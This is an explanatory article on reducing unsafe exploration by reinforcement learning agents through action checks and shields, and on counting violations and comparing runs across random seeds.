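# Self-checking steps that reduce unsafe exploration by reinforcement learning agents during training

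## Unsafe exploration and the step that checks an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error rather than by being shown the right actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought the most reward. Engineers have used the method to train programs for board games, robots and simulated cars. Its weakness is that an agent usually finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Researchers call the problem of learning without causing such harm safe exploration. One group of solutions adds a step that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones before the agent takes them. An engineer who knows the environment can supply this check, or the agent can be made to check its own actions.

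### Learning by trial

At each step the agent observes a state *s*, picks an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. An agent that only repeated the best action it knew would never discover a better one, so it also has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In the simplest method, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and its preferred action otherwise.

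A world of six squares is enough to show what goes wrong:

```
A  B  C
S  L  G
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach the goal G. L is lava. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Reaching G earns 10 points, falling into the lava costs 10, either one ends the episode, and every other move costs 1. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for each action in each square, all zero at the start, and after every move it adjusts the entry it has just used:

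Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

α (say 0.1) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Before the first fall, the entries for "right" and "up" in square S are both zero, and the agent has no other information to distinguish them. An agent that moves purely at random falls into the lava before reaching G in ten episodes out of eleven, on average. The first fall from S moves the entry for "right" to −1, and the second moves it to −1.9. Soon the agent prefers the route over the top, which is safe. It still falls sometimes, because its random moves don't depend on the table. With ε at 0.1, one move in forty from S and one in forty from B go into the lava. That comes to about one episode in twenty, or about fifty falls in the next thousand episodes.

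In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed unsafe exploration as one of five problems they thought were ready for experiments. They argued that exploration is dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and that common methods, which either act at random or treat untried actions optimistically, make no attempt to avoid disaster. A mistake in a video game loses a life, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground, and an agent can get trapped in a state it cannot leave. They also suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since consistently following a bad plan for a long time may do more harm than scattered random moves. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell a dangerous experiment from a harmless one. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger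 or a book about tigers.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test worlds, includes one similar to the lava grid, an island where a robot must walk to a goal without touching the water, "even during learning". The experimenters trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Both learned the route, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. The agents received their distance from the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm had a way to use it as a constraint. These figures leave out the worst-performing quarter of 20 runs, which the experimenters excluded to reduce noise.

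### Constraints and violations

A safety constraint is a rule, stated beforehand, about what must not happen: in the grid, the agent must never enter L. A violation is an event in which the agent breaks the rule. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, use the common formal version. A cost function *C* assigns 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to every other. J_C(π) is the total cost, with later costs discounted, that an agent following policy π runs up on average in an episode. The policy is acceptable if

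J_C(π) ≤ β

where β is a budget. A budget of zero forbids every violation. Mani and colleagues set it to 1 in a driving simulator where each collision costs 1, and to 10 in two navigation tasks. An agent with a budget of 10 can cross several hazard zones and still satisfy the constraint, which is worth remembering whenever a paper describes an agent as safe.

An agent that satisfies a constraint at the end of training may still have violated it earlier. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe learning methods, has a task in which a simulated humanoid must keep its speed-related cost within a budget. Every method met the budget at the end, though all but one had exceeded it during training, which final scores alone would not show. A check can reduce unsafe exploration only if it runs while the agent explores. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of simulated tutoring systems, reports an even larger gap between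 training and final behavior for an agent whose actions are filtered only at evaluation. During training, that agent behaved exactly like an unconstrained one, which broke the constraints in nearly every episode.

### One step with a check

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function φ of a state and an action that returns 1 if the action counts as safe in that state and 0 otherwise. If the agent is on S and its policy selects "right", the check returns φ(S, right) = 0. A correction rule then replaces "right" with "up", the environment executes the replacement, and the agent lands on A with a reward of −1. If the policy had selected "up" itself, the check would have returned 1 and left the action unchanged.

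After the check corrects an action, the designer has to decide which action the agent records. If the agent records the action it proposed with the reward it received, it stores the results of "up" under "right" in its table. The two entries drift towards the same value, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing "right" and will walk into the lava if the check is removed after training. If it records the executed action, the table stays accurate, but the entry for "right" remains at zero, which looks better than the small negative numbers around it until the agent has found the goal. A third option is to record the proposed action and add a penalty for needing a correction, so that the policy itself learns to avoid the lava. Krasowski and colleagues expect the proposed action to suit algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour, and the executed action to suit algorithms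 that can learn from any behaviour. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tying the reward to the executed action, since a correction otherwise breaks the link between actions and their rewards.

In the grid, the check only has to look one move ahead, but in other environments it has to look further. Könighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone that can enter a cell beside a building, where wind can push it off course. The cell is free, but whichever way the drone moves from there, the wind can drive it into the wall. A check that tested only the next cell would let the drone enter, and it would then have no safe action left. The function φ therefore has to return 0 for any action after which the agent might run out of safe actions, even if the crash would come many steps later.

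### Masking, replacement and projection

Designers correct unsafe actions in three main ways. Masking removes them before the agent chooses. On square S, if a policy gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and each other move 0.1, masking "right" raises each remaining move to one third. Replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe action or a fixed fallback such as braking. Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the nearest safe action. This requires a measure of distance between actions, and on the grid there is no good way to decide which move is nearest to "right".

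A steering action can be a number from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If a narrow lane makes only values from −0.4 to 0.4 safe, Krasowski and colleagues propose masking the unsafe values by scaling the agent's whole range down to the safe range, so that −1 becomes −0.4 and 1 becomes 0.4.

| Response | Agent proposes 0.7 (unsafe) | Agent proposes 0.3 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by rescaling | 0.28 | 0.12 |
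| Replacement, random | any value from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Replacement, fixed fallback of 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The choice of method affects what the agent explores. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, so the agent collects far more experience there than in the middle. A fixed fallback similarly overrepresents the fallback action. Random replacement spreads the extra experience evenly but adds randomness beyond the policy's own. Masking keeps the agent's own pattern of exploration but requires the most from the check, which must supply a reasonably large set of safe actions before the agent chooses. If the check can verify only one or two, the agent has too few to compare and cannot learn properly. Replacement with a fallback requires only a verdict on the proposed action and one action known to be safe. In complicated scenes where computing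 the whole safe set takes too long, Krasowski and colleagues consider a fallback the only feasible kind of replacement.

### Who supplies the check

Engineers built simple checks long before anyone studied them in this form. Amodei and colleagues mention a helicopter that overrides its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is a supplied check, since its knowledge comes from outside the agent. It works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write the full list for an agent running a power grid. A shield is a more systematic supplied check. Its builders state the safety rule formally, often in temporal logic (a language for rules about what may happen over time), and compute the safe actions from a model of the environment. The model can be cruder than reality, but it must include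 everything that affects safety because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, the guarantee holds only relative to the model.

A self-check judges an action using the agent's own policy, a model the agent has learned, or the same language model that chooses the actions. Mani and colleagues cite methods that train a safety critic, which estimates the chance that an action leads to failure, and block actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Engineers don't have to map the hazards by hand, but a critic that starts with no knowledge of them has to learn from the agent's failures unless earlier data or a simulator provides examples. A language model may already have learned relevant facts from text.

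Some methods require some prior knowledge of the environment but not a full model. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) cites work in which the agent learns the constraint but starts with a safe fallback action. To reach zero violations, these methods generally assume that the harm in any one step is bounded and that the fallback behaviour satisfies the constraint by a known margin, both of which someone must know in advance.

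Amodei and colleagues had already identified the difficulty with self-checks while discussing human supervision. People cannot review every exploratory action, so the agent has to decide which ones are risky enough to ask about, and an inexperienced agent lacks the judgement to do this.

### Misses and false alarms

A check can miss an unsafe action or raise a false alarm by rejecting a safe one. The function φ of Krasowski and colleagues may raise false alarms but never misses an unsafe action, provided that the model behind it covers everything the real system can do, because it overestimates the range of outcomes an action might have. Learned checks have no such guarantee and can make both errors. Moving their threshold makes one error less frequent and the other more frequent.

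*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moved into lava in a text-based grid because it had miscounted its column. It was walking along below the lava and reasoned that it was "directly underneath the clear gap to the right of the lava". It then moved up into the lava, and the episode ended with a penalty. In another episode, the agent waited until it had passed the last lava tile before moving up, and reached the goal in ten steps. Two illustrated episodes are too few to show how often the error occurs, but they show that an agent can consider the right danger in words and still get its own position wrong. A second check by the same model could easily repeat the miscount.

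False alarms are harder to notice because they cause no accidents. Suppose the check in the six-square world rejects any move onto a square that touches the lava. That rules out B, and the only safe route to G runs through B, so the agent will never reach G. But since it will never fall into the lava either, the check would get a perfect score if we counted only violations.

The number of accidents is the number of unsafe actions the agent proposes multiplied by the miss rate, which is the share of those actions that the check passes. The check can also change how many unsafe actions the agent proposes. An agent that never experiences the lava, and isn't penalized when the check corrects it, may keep proposing to enter the lava throughout training.

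### Training without a check

To learn what a check contributes, experimenters compare agents that have one with agents that don't. The simplest of the agents without a check also has no safety term. In the grid, that means removing the 10-point penalty for the lava. The agent would still learn to avoid L, but only because falling in ends the episode before it can collect the reward at G.

A fixed penalty restores the deduction, so the agent in the opening example was already of this type. But the size of the penalty is hard to set. If the penalty is 2 for a fall and 1 for each step, an agent that has not yet found the goal does better to jump into the lava than to wander for three steps. A large penalty can instead make an agent too cautious. Mani and colleagues trained agents on variants of the island world and found that early penalties made them rate every square as dangerous, so they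 ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers added each square's distance from the water to the agents' input, the agents explored more widely and learned the route.

Lagrangian methods adjust the price during training. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ, the multiplier, is the current price of a violation. After each batch of episodes the algorithm updates the price:

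λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − β))

The step size η controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. For example, the agent that moves at random in the grid falls about 0.91 times per episode. With a budget of 0.01, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero, its first batch raises the multiplier to 0.09, which is far too low to deter the agent from falling. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the scheme as a feedback controller, like a thermostat, and aims to reduce its oscillation during training. Some variants learn a separate multiplier for each state, and the standard update then makes training oscillate severely, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

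Fixed penalties and Lagrangian multipliers both require the agent to commit violations before it can learn to avoid them, however they are tuned. A fixed penalty is part of the reward for a violation, so the agent's estimates change only after it commits one. A multiplier rises only when the agent's measured violations exceed the allowed level. A neural network can generalise from one fall to similar places, which reduces the number of violations needed, but not to zero without prior data or a simulator. In ten runs with different random seeds, the violation rate of the Lagrangian-style method in *MC-CPO* settled near zero only after an initial period of violations. Krasowski and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can be unsafe in training, "especially initially". They find it understandable that most research on safe reinforcement learning relies on these methods, because they need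 no model of the environment, and consider them promising where an unsafe action does no major damage.

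## Counting unsafe choices and comparing runs across seeds

How much a check appears to reduce violations depends on what the experimenters count and on chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions. The same agent trained with a different seed can commit far more or far fewer violations.

### What to count

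The simplest measure is the total number of violations during training. For a robot, this is the measure closest to the cost of repairs. Two totals are comparable only if both agents trained for the same length, which experimenters can measure in steps or in episodes. Suppose the agent in the lava grid moves at random behind a faulty check, which blocks "right" on S but misses "down" on B. The check reduces falls per episode from 0.91 to 0.67, or by 27 per cent. But it also lengthens the average episode from about 6 moves to about 19, because the agent can no longer fall from its first square. Falls per thousand moves therefore drop from 156 to 36, or by 77 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who has only one can easily misjudge the check.

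A plain count of unsafe episodes also doesn't measure how serious each violation was. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained controllers for a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had to stay below a ceiling. Among their agents without a check, one type of quadrotor agent exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres, while one type of vehicle agent left its lane by 77 metres. Either violation makes an episode unsafe, so they also reported the largest excess and the sum of all excesses over an episode.

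Where the constraint is a budget, the natural measure is how far the agent goes over it. *CRAX* defines cumulative violation as

CumViol(π) = 1 / (β (*T*₁ − *T*₀)) × ∫ max(*Ĉ*(*t*) − β, 0) d*t*

The integral runs over training, from step *T*₀ to step *T*₁. *Ĉ*(*t*) is the policy's cost per episode in an evaluation after *t* steps, and β is the budget, which is 25 in the benchmark. The result is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget, so 0.5 means an average overshoot of half the budget.

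An average of this kind can't distinguish a brief, large excess over the budget from a long, small one. An agent with a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 from then on scores 0.2, as does one whose cost stays at 30 throughout. Violations within the budget don't affect the score. Because the formula uses evaluations of the policy instead of a running tally of training steps, it can also miss accidents that happen only when the agent explores.

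The measure is still far more informative than a final score. *CRAX* pairs it with a measure of learning speed, the area under the reward curve divided by the length of training and by the best final reward on the task. P3O, a method that raises its penalty on cost when the agent exceeds the budget, learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. Its average learning speed was 0.59, against 0.51 and 0.48 for the other two. P3O also overshot the budget the most during training on five of the six tasks where any method exceeded it. On the humanoid speed task, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. The two Lagrangian methods had similar final results, but the one designed to damp swings in the multiplier overshot less on every task where either exceeded the budget. All these results come from ten seeds. None of the methods blocks actions, so the comparison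 is between ways of penalizing violations, but a study of self-checks could use the same two measures.

On the two tasks without overshoot, even an agent that ignored costs finished within the budget, so a safety method's perfect record on those tasks doesn't show that the method works. Without the unconstrained agent for comparison, an experimenter might not have noticed this.

Checks also have an intervention rate, the share of steps in which the check changes the agent's action. A falling rate may mean that the agent has learned to propose safe actions, or that it now stays where nothing needs correcting. A high rate can come from unsafe proposals or from false alarms. In a simulator, experimenters can tell which by copying the state and executing the blocked action in the copy. Masking leaves no interventions to count, but experimenters can record how much probability the policy would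 have given to the forbidden actions without the mask.

Many papers count only the finished policy's violations and omit those during training. For a checked agent, the count also depends on whether the check is still running. Yun and colleagues tested both cases with the quadrotor, whose flight policy they had trained with a check that projects each proposed action onto a set of safe ones. Their most accurate agent stayed below the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes with the check on, but broke through it in every episode with the check off. A network trained without any safety mechanism was also safe in all 1,000 episodes when they added the check for the test, but training with the check gave tracking errors 41 to 45 per cent lower.

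### Why a single run misleads

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value overstates the evidence for a difference, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look lopsided by chance. But an experimenter who trains each of two algorithms five times sees only one split and can't tell whether it is lopsided by chance. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

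Repeating a run with the same seed tests whether the software is reproducible but adds no information about the algorithm. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs with one seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely, even though all other settings were the same.

The number of seeds needed depends on the task. *CRAX* trained every method with 20 seeds and calculated how the 95 per cent confidence interval on the final scores changed as seeds were added one by one. On average, the interval was ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5 per cent on the easiest tasks and ±30 per cent on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar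 scores, so a narrow interval from three seeds can be due to chance.

The runs that matter most for safety may be rare. If one training run in twenty goes badly wrong, an experiment with five seeds has a 23 per cent chance of including such a run, and one with ten seeds has a 40 per cent chance. Reporting the worst seed's violations is therefore useful, but they are comparable only between groups with the same number of seeds, because the worst of twenty runs will usually be worse than the worst of five.

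Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined the problem on a larger scale by running five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs, of the size that published papers had used. The median scores varied so much between sets that some published rankings could easily have been reversed. They estimated that median scores would need 50 to 100 runs per game, more than most research groups can run, and recommended making better use of small numbers of runs instead.

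Three statistical tools help experimenters compare runs across seeds. The first is the bootstrap interval. From *N* runs, the experimenter draws *N* at random with replacement, so some runs may be repeated and others left out, and calculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval. If there are several tasks, the experimenter draws separately within each. The second tool, the performance profile, is a curve showing what share of runs exceeded each possible score. The third, the interquartile mean, is the average of the runs left after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. It is less sensitive than the mean to a single freak result, and experimenters can use it to detect an improvement with far fewer runs than they would need with the median.

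Agarwal and colleagues designed these tools for game scores, and the interquartile mean is less suited to accidents. Discarding a freak high score in one game does no harm because it is weak evidence about the algorithm, but a freak number of crashes may be the most important result of the experiment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* similarly left out the worst quarter of its runs. Performance profiles avoid this problem because they include every run.

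### Five seeds with and without a check

The following numbers are invented. Two groups of agents train on the same task for the same number of steps with seeds 1 to 5. The table gives each agent's total violations during training.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 40 | 55 | 38 | 61 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 47 |
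| Checked | 3 | 0 | 2 | 41 | 1 | 9.4 | 2 | 2 |

The check prevents 80 per cent of violations by the mean and 96 per cent by the median. The gap is due to seed 4, which accounts for 41 of the 47 violations in the checked group. The median and the interquartile mean would not change if seed 4 had 4,100 violations. An operator who trains hundreds of robots and pays for all the damage should look at the mean. An operator who will train only one should know that one checked run in five did about as badly as an unchecked run. A performance profile shows this by giving the share of seeds above each number of violations. All the unchecked seeds have more than 10 violations, as does one checked seed in five. Three in five unchecked seeds and one in five checked seeds have more than 40.

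The check reduced violations in all five pairs. If it had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance of all five agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the p-value of a two-sided sign test, and it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It is also the lowest p-value that five pairs can give. Six pairs in agreement would give 0.031. A paper that makes ten such comparisons and corrects for multiple comparisons needs at least nine seeds for any of them to reach significance.

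A test that takes account of the size of the differences gives the same p-value here. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, uses a permutation test that adds up the paired differences and then recalculates the sum for every combination of signs. Five differences have 32 combinations, and only two give a sum as extreme as the observed one, so p is again 0.0625. A standard rank test that ignores the pairing and ranks all ten runs together gives p = 0.032, so whether the result is significant at the usual 0.05 level depends on the test.

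This is a good reason to follow Agarwal and colleagues, who advise against significance tests and recommend intervals that show the size of an effect. In the example, the average reduction is 38.6 violations, with a bootstrap interval from about 28 to 48. The interval for the checked mean is wide, from 0.8 to 25.4, because a third of the bootstrap samples leave out seed 4 while others include it two or three times. Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues, who pooled results from 26 games, found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and good with ten. For readers who still want a test, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares the common ones by how often they produce false positives and how often they detect real differences. It also covers groups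 with unequal variances and data that are not normally distributed, and violation counts like these would have both problems.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also suggests using a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of future runs, such as nine in ten. This is closer to what someone about to train a robot wants to know than a confidence interval, which estimates where the average lies. With five runs, the tolerance interval would be very wide.

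The two runs in each column of the table share a seed, but this matches them much less closely than giving one patient two treatments would. A seed only fixes a stream of random numbers. Both agents with seed 4 begin with the same network weights and usually in the same state. But as soon as the check changes an action, the two agents enter different states, gather different experience and update their networks differently. If the check picks its replacement action at random, it also uses up a number from the stream, so every later number serves a different purpose in the two runs. After a few episodes, the runs have little in common. Seed 4 is the worst in both rows, but this is weak evidence that the seed is unlucky, because two unrelated rows of five would have their worst entry in the same column one time in five.

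Where pairing works, it cancels variation that the two runs share, so fewer runs are enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends it, and proposes controlling the randomness in the agent separately from the randomness in the environment. An experimenter can do this by using separate random-number streams for the starting weights, the starting states and exploration. The check can then draw from its own stream without affecting the others.

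### What zero violations show

Checked agents often finish an experiment without a violation, but the chance of one may still be above zero. If an agent breaks the constraint with probability *p* in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of *n* clean episodes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 clean episodes, a violation rate of up to 0.3 per cent is plausible, and after 10,000, a rate of up to 0.03 per cent.

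The formula requires independent episodes, and episodes from one seed are not independent. During training, the policy in each episode depends on the episodes before it. After training, every test episode uses the same network, so they all share any blind spot it has. In the invented example, the checked agent with seed 2 had no violations. If it trained for 1,000 episodes, the formula would put the upper limit on its violation rate at 0.3 per cent. Over the same length of training, the agent with seed 4 and the same check had 41 violations, or 4.1 per cent. Seed 2's clean record describes only one run and did not predict the violations in another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes the same point about its own tests, noting that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds.

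Yun and colleagues report their results in more detail than most. They trained eight methods with the same ten seeds, and used periodic ten-episode evaluations during training to select one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) per seed. They then tested each selected checkpoint for 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 per method. They report the overall share of safe episodes, the interquartile mean across seeds with its interval, the worst seed, and the largest single violation.

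Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to keep the expected cost within a limit but has no checking step, shows most clearly why all of these measures should be reported. The interquartile mean alone makes it look much safer than it was. On the quadrotor task, its interquartile mean was 83 per cent safe episodes, but 70 per cent of all episodes were safe, and its worst seed had no safe episodes.

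The checked agents of Yun and colleagues had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either task. If those episodes were independent, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.03 per cent, but they come from only ten networks. Ten training runs without a violation are compatible with a failure in as many as one run in four (26 per cent by the exact formula). In a harder version of the quadrotor task, with two walls as well as a ceiling, all ten runs also shared a single copy of the recovery policy on which the check depends, so they did not test whether another copy would have worked as well. All test episodes on every task began in states from which that policy could bring the system back to safety. Yun and colleagues base their confidence in the check on a proof, and the tests agree with it. For a learned check without a proof, the same results would be much weaker evidence of safety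 than the number of episodes suggests.

Their protocol also tests selected checkpoints rather than behavior during exploration. On the vehicle task, an unchecked agent penalized 1,000 for every unsafe step was safe in all 10,000 test episodes, as was the checked agent. Nothing stopped the unchecked agent from leaving the lane during training. The test results do not include how often it did so, which would be the most interesting figure for studying exploration.

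The choice of which checkpoint to report can also make a method look better than it is. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers had reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its score at the end. When they applied the best-score rule to an older algorithm, its scores rose far above those of the newer one that had supposedly beaten it. Yun and colleagues applied one rule to all eight methods, which keeps their comparison even, but a policy whose safety fluctuated during training will still look steadier than it was.

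### A fair comparison

The basic comparison runs the same learning algorithm with and without the check. Both versions have to use the same code, because differences between libraries can exceed the effect of the check. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same size of network and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues repeat the comparison between checked and unchecked agents with five learning algorithms.

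Even with identical code, comparing checked and unchecked agents mixes several effects. A check adds knowledge of the hazards to training and can also stop the agent. The unchecked agent trains without either of these, and often isn't penalized for violations. Adding two more groups of agents makes it possible to separate these effects.

| Group | Pays for violations | Receives the check's verdicts | Check can block actions |
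|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | no | no | no |
| Penalty | yes | no | no |
| Information | yes | yes | no |
| Checked | yes | yes | yes |

In the lava grid, an agent in the information group would receive four extra inputs on every square, one for each direction, with a 0 for any move into the lava. It could still make that move. If it has almost as few violations as the checked agent, most of the benefit came from the information and blocking added little. If it has as many violations as the penalty agent, the benefit came from blocking. A distance input helped the island agents of Mani and colleagues, which is one reason to expect some benefit from information alone. Experimenters who want to study a check without any penalty can remove the penalty, provided they do so for both the information and checked groups.

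Every group should also get the same number of tuning trials, because a badly chosen penalty makes a penalty agent easy to beat. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, a vehicle agent trained with a penalty of 1 was safe in 1.8 per cent of episodes, while one trained with a penalty of 1,000 was safe in all of them. If they had published only the smaller penalty, the case for a check would have looked very strong. Settings unrelated to safety can matter just as much. In *CRAX*, reducing the limit on how far each update can move the policy raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. Giving all groups identical settings is still unfair if those settings were chosen because they suited the checked agent. The final comparison should use new seeds, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the seed itself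 should not be tuned.

Equal computing effort is harder to define, because the check may need its own training. The check that Yun and colleagues use depends on a recovery policy that learns by trial and error before the main training starts. On the vehicle task, this early phase took only 14 minutes, compared with more than four hours for the main training, but it used 3 million simulated steps, compared with 1 million for the main training. An episode of the early phase ends when the agent either reaches safety or breaks the constraint, so violations can occur before the main training begins. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would belong in the total.

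Finally, comparisons have to report rewards alongside violations, or an agent that does nothing useful can rank best. The vehicle in these experiments had to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, in a lane that allows only 1.8 metres. One of the rival checked methods was safe in every episode, but its average sideways error was 1.75 metres, almost the same as the 1.77 metres a vehicle would have if it ignored the path and drove straight down the middle of the lane. The main method of Yun and colleagues was equally safe, with an error of 0.53 metres.

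## What can be proved about a check

Even after many runs without a safety violation, the next one could contain one. A proof can rule out violations in every run, as long as its assumptions hold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted a technique for enforcing safety rules on running systems to agents that are still learning.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while its valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, and the agent has to learn to keep energy use low.

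### Building a shield

The engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for the tank is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The second line covers a valve that is open now and closed at the next step. The valve must then stay closed for two more steps, which makes three seconds in all. The third line applies the same rule to a valve that opens.

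This is a safety rule in the technical sense, because any breach happens at a definite moment and can't be undone by later events. "The tank must be full at some point" is not a safety rule, because no finite record can show that the agent has broken it. Software can translate a safety rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and moves to an error state at the first breach. The automaton for the tank has to store the valve's current setting and how long it has been in place.

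The engineers also supply a model of the environment. The model must allow everything the real tank can do, though it may also allow things that never happen. It lists the possible changes in the water level without giving their probabilities, and it leaves out the heater. The effort of computing a shield therefore depends only on the rule and the parts of the environment that affect it.

A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game records the current states of the automaton and the model. The environment moves by producing any observation the model allows, and the agent moves by choosing an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The environment is treated as an opponent to plan for the worst case. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing,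 whatever the environment does. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them.

If the game is in state *g* and the latest observation is *l*, the shield allows these actions:

allowed(*g*, *l*) = {*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ W}

Here δ gives the next state of the game. A masking shield lets the agent choose only from this set, and a replacement shield replaces any action outside the set with a fixed action from it. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

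### The limits for the water tank

To find W, the program starts with every state in which the rule has not yet been broken. It then repeatedly removes any state from which no action is sure to keep the agent among the remaining states. If we measure the level in whole litres, it has to stay between 1 and 99, and the program finds the upper limit for opening the valve in three rounds.

Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98 litres. The valve has to stay open for a third second, which can bring the level to 100, so the program removes this state. In the next round it removes the state in which the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96, because another second can bring the level to 98. If the valve is closed and the level is 94, opening it can lead to the 96-litre state just removed. The agent can still leave the valve closed, so this state stays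 in W, but the shield blocks "open". If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can rise to at most 95, 97 and then 99, after which the agent can close the valve. The highest level at which the shield allows "open" is therefore 99 − 3 × 2 = 93.

The lower limit works in the same way. Three seconds with the valve closed can remove 3 litres, so an agent that closes it at 4 litres may end up with 1. If it closed the valve at 3 litres, the tank could run dry, so the shield blocks closing below 4. The following table gives the limits of W at each stage:

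| Time at the current setting | Highest safe level, valve open | Lowest safe level, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 97 | 2 |
| 3 seconds or more | 99 | 1 |

A tank that holds 96 litres one second after the valve opened is still 4 litres short of a breach, but no action is now guaranteed to prevent one. The same was true of the drone beside the building.

Sometimes no shield exists. At 1 litre the agent is safe only because an open valve brings in at least as much water as can flow out. If the inflow could drop to half a litre a second, the outflow could drain the tank even if the valve stayed open. The agent could not win from any level, so W would be empty.

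### Why a shielded agent stays safe

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield correct if the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. The proof is by induction and assumes that the agent starts in W.

Suppose the agent is in W at step *t*. By the definition of W, it has at least one action that keeps it in W whatever the environment does, so the allowed set is not empty. The shield allows only these actions, so the agent is still in W at step *t* + 1. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Since no state in W breaks the rule, the agent never breaks it.

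The argument does not depend on the policy. It holds for an untrained network, for random actions and for a policy that changes after every step, so it covers exploration as well as the finished agent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for environments with continuous states, where engineers usually call the check a safety filter.

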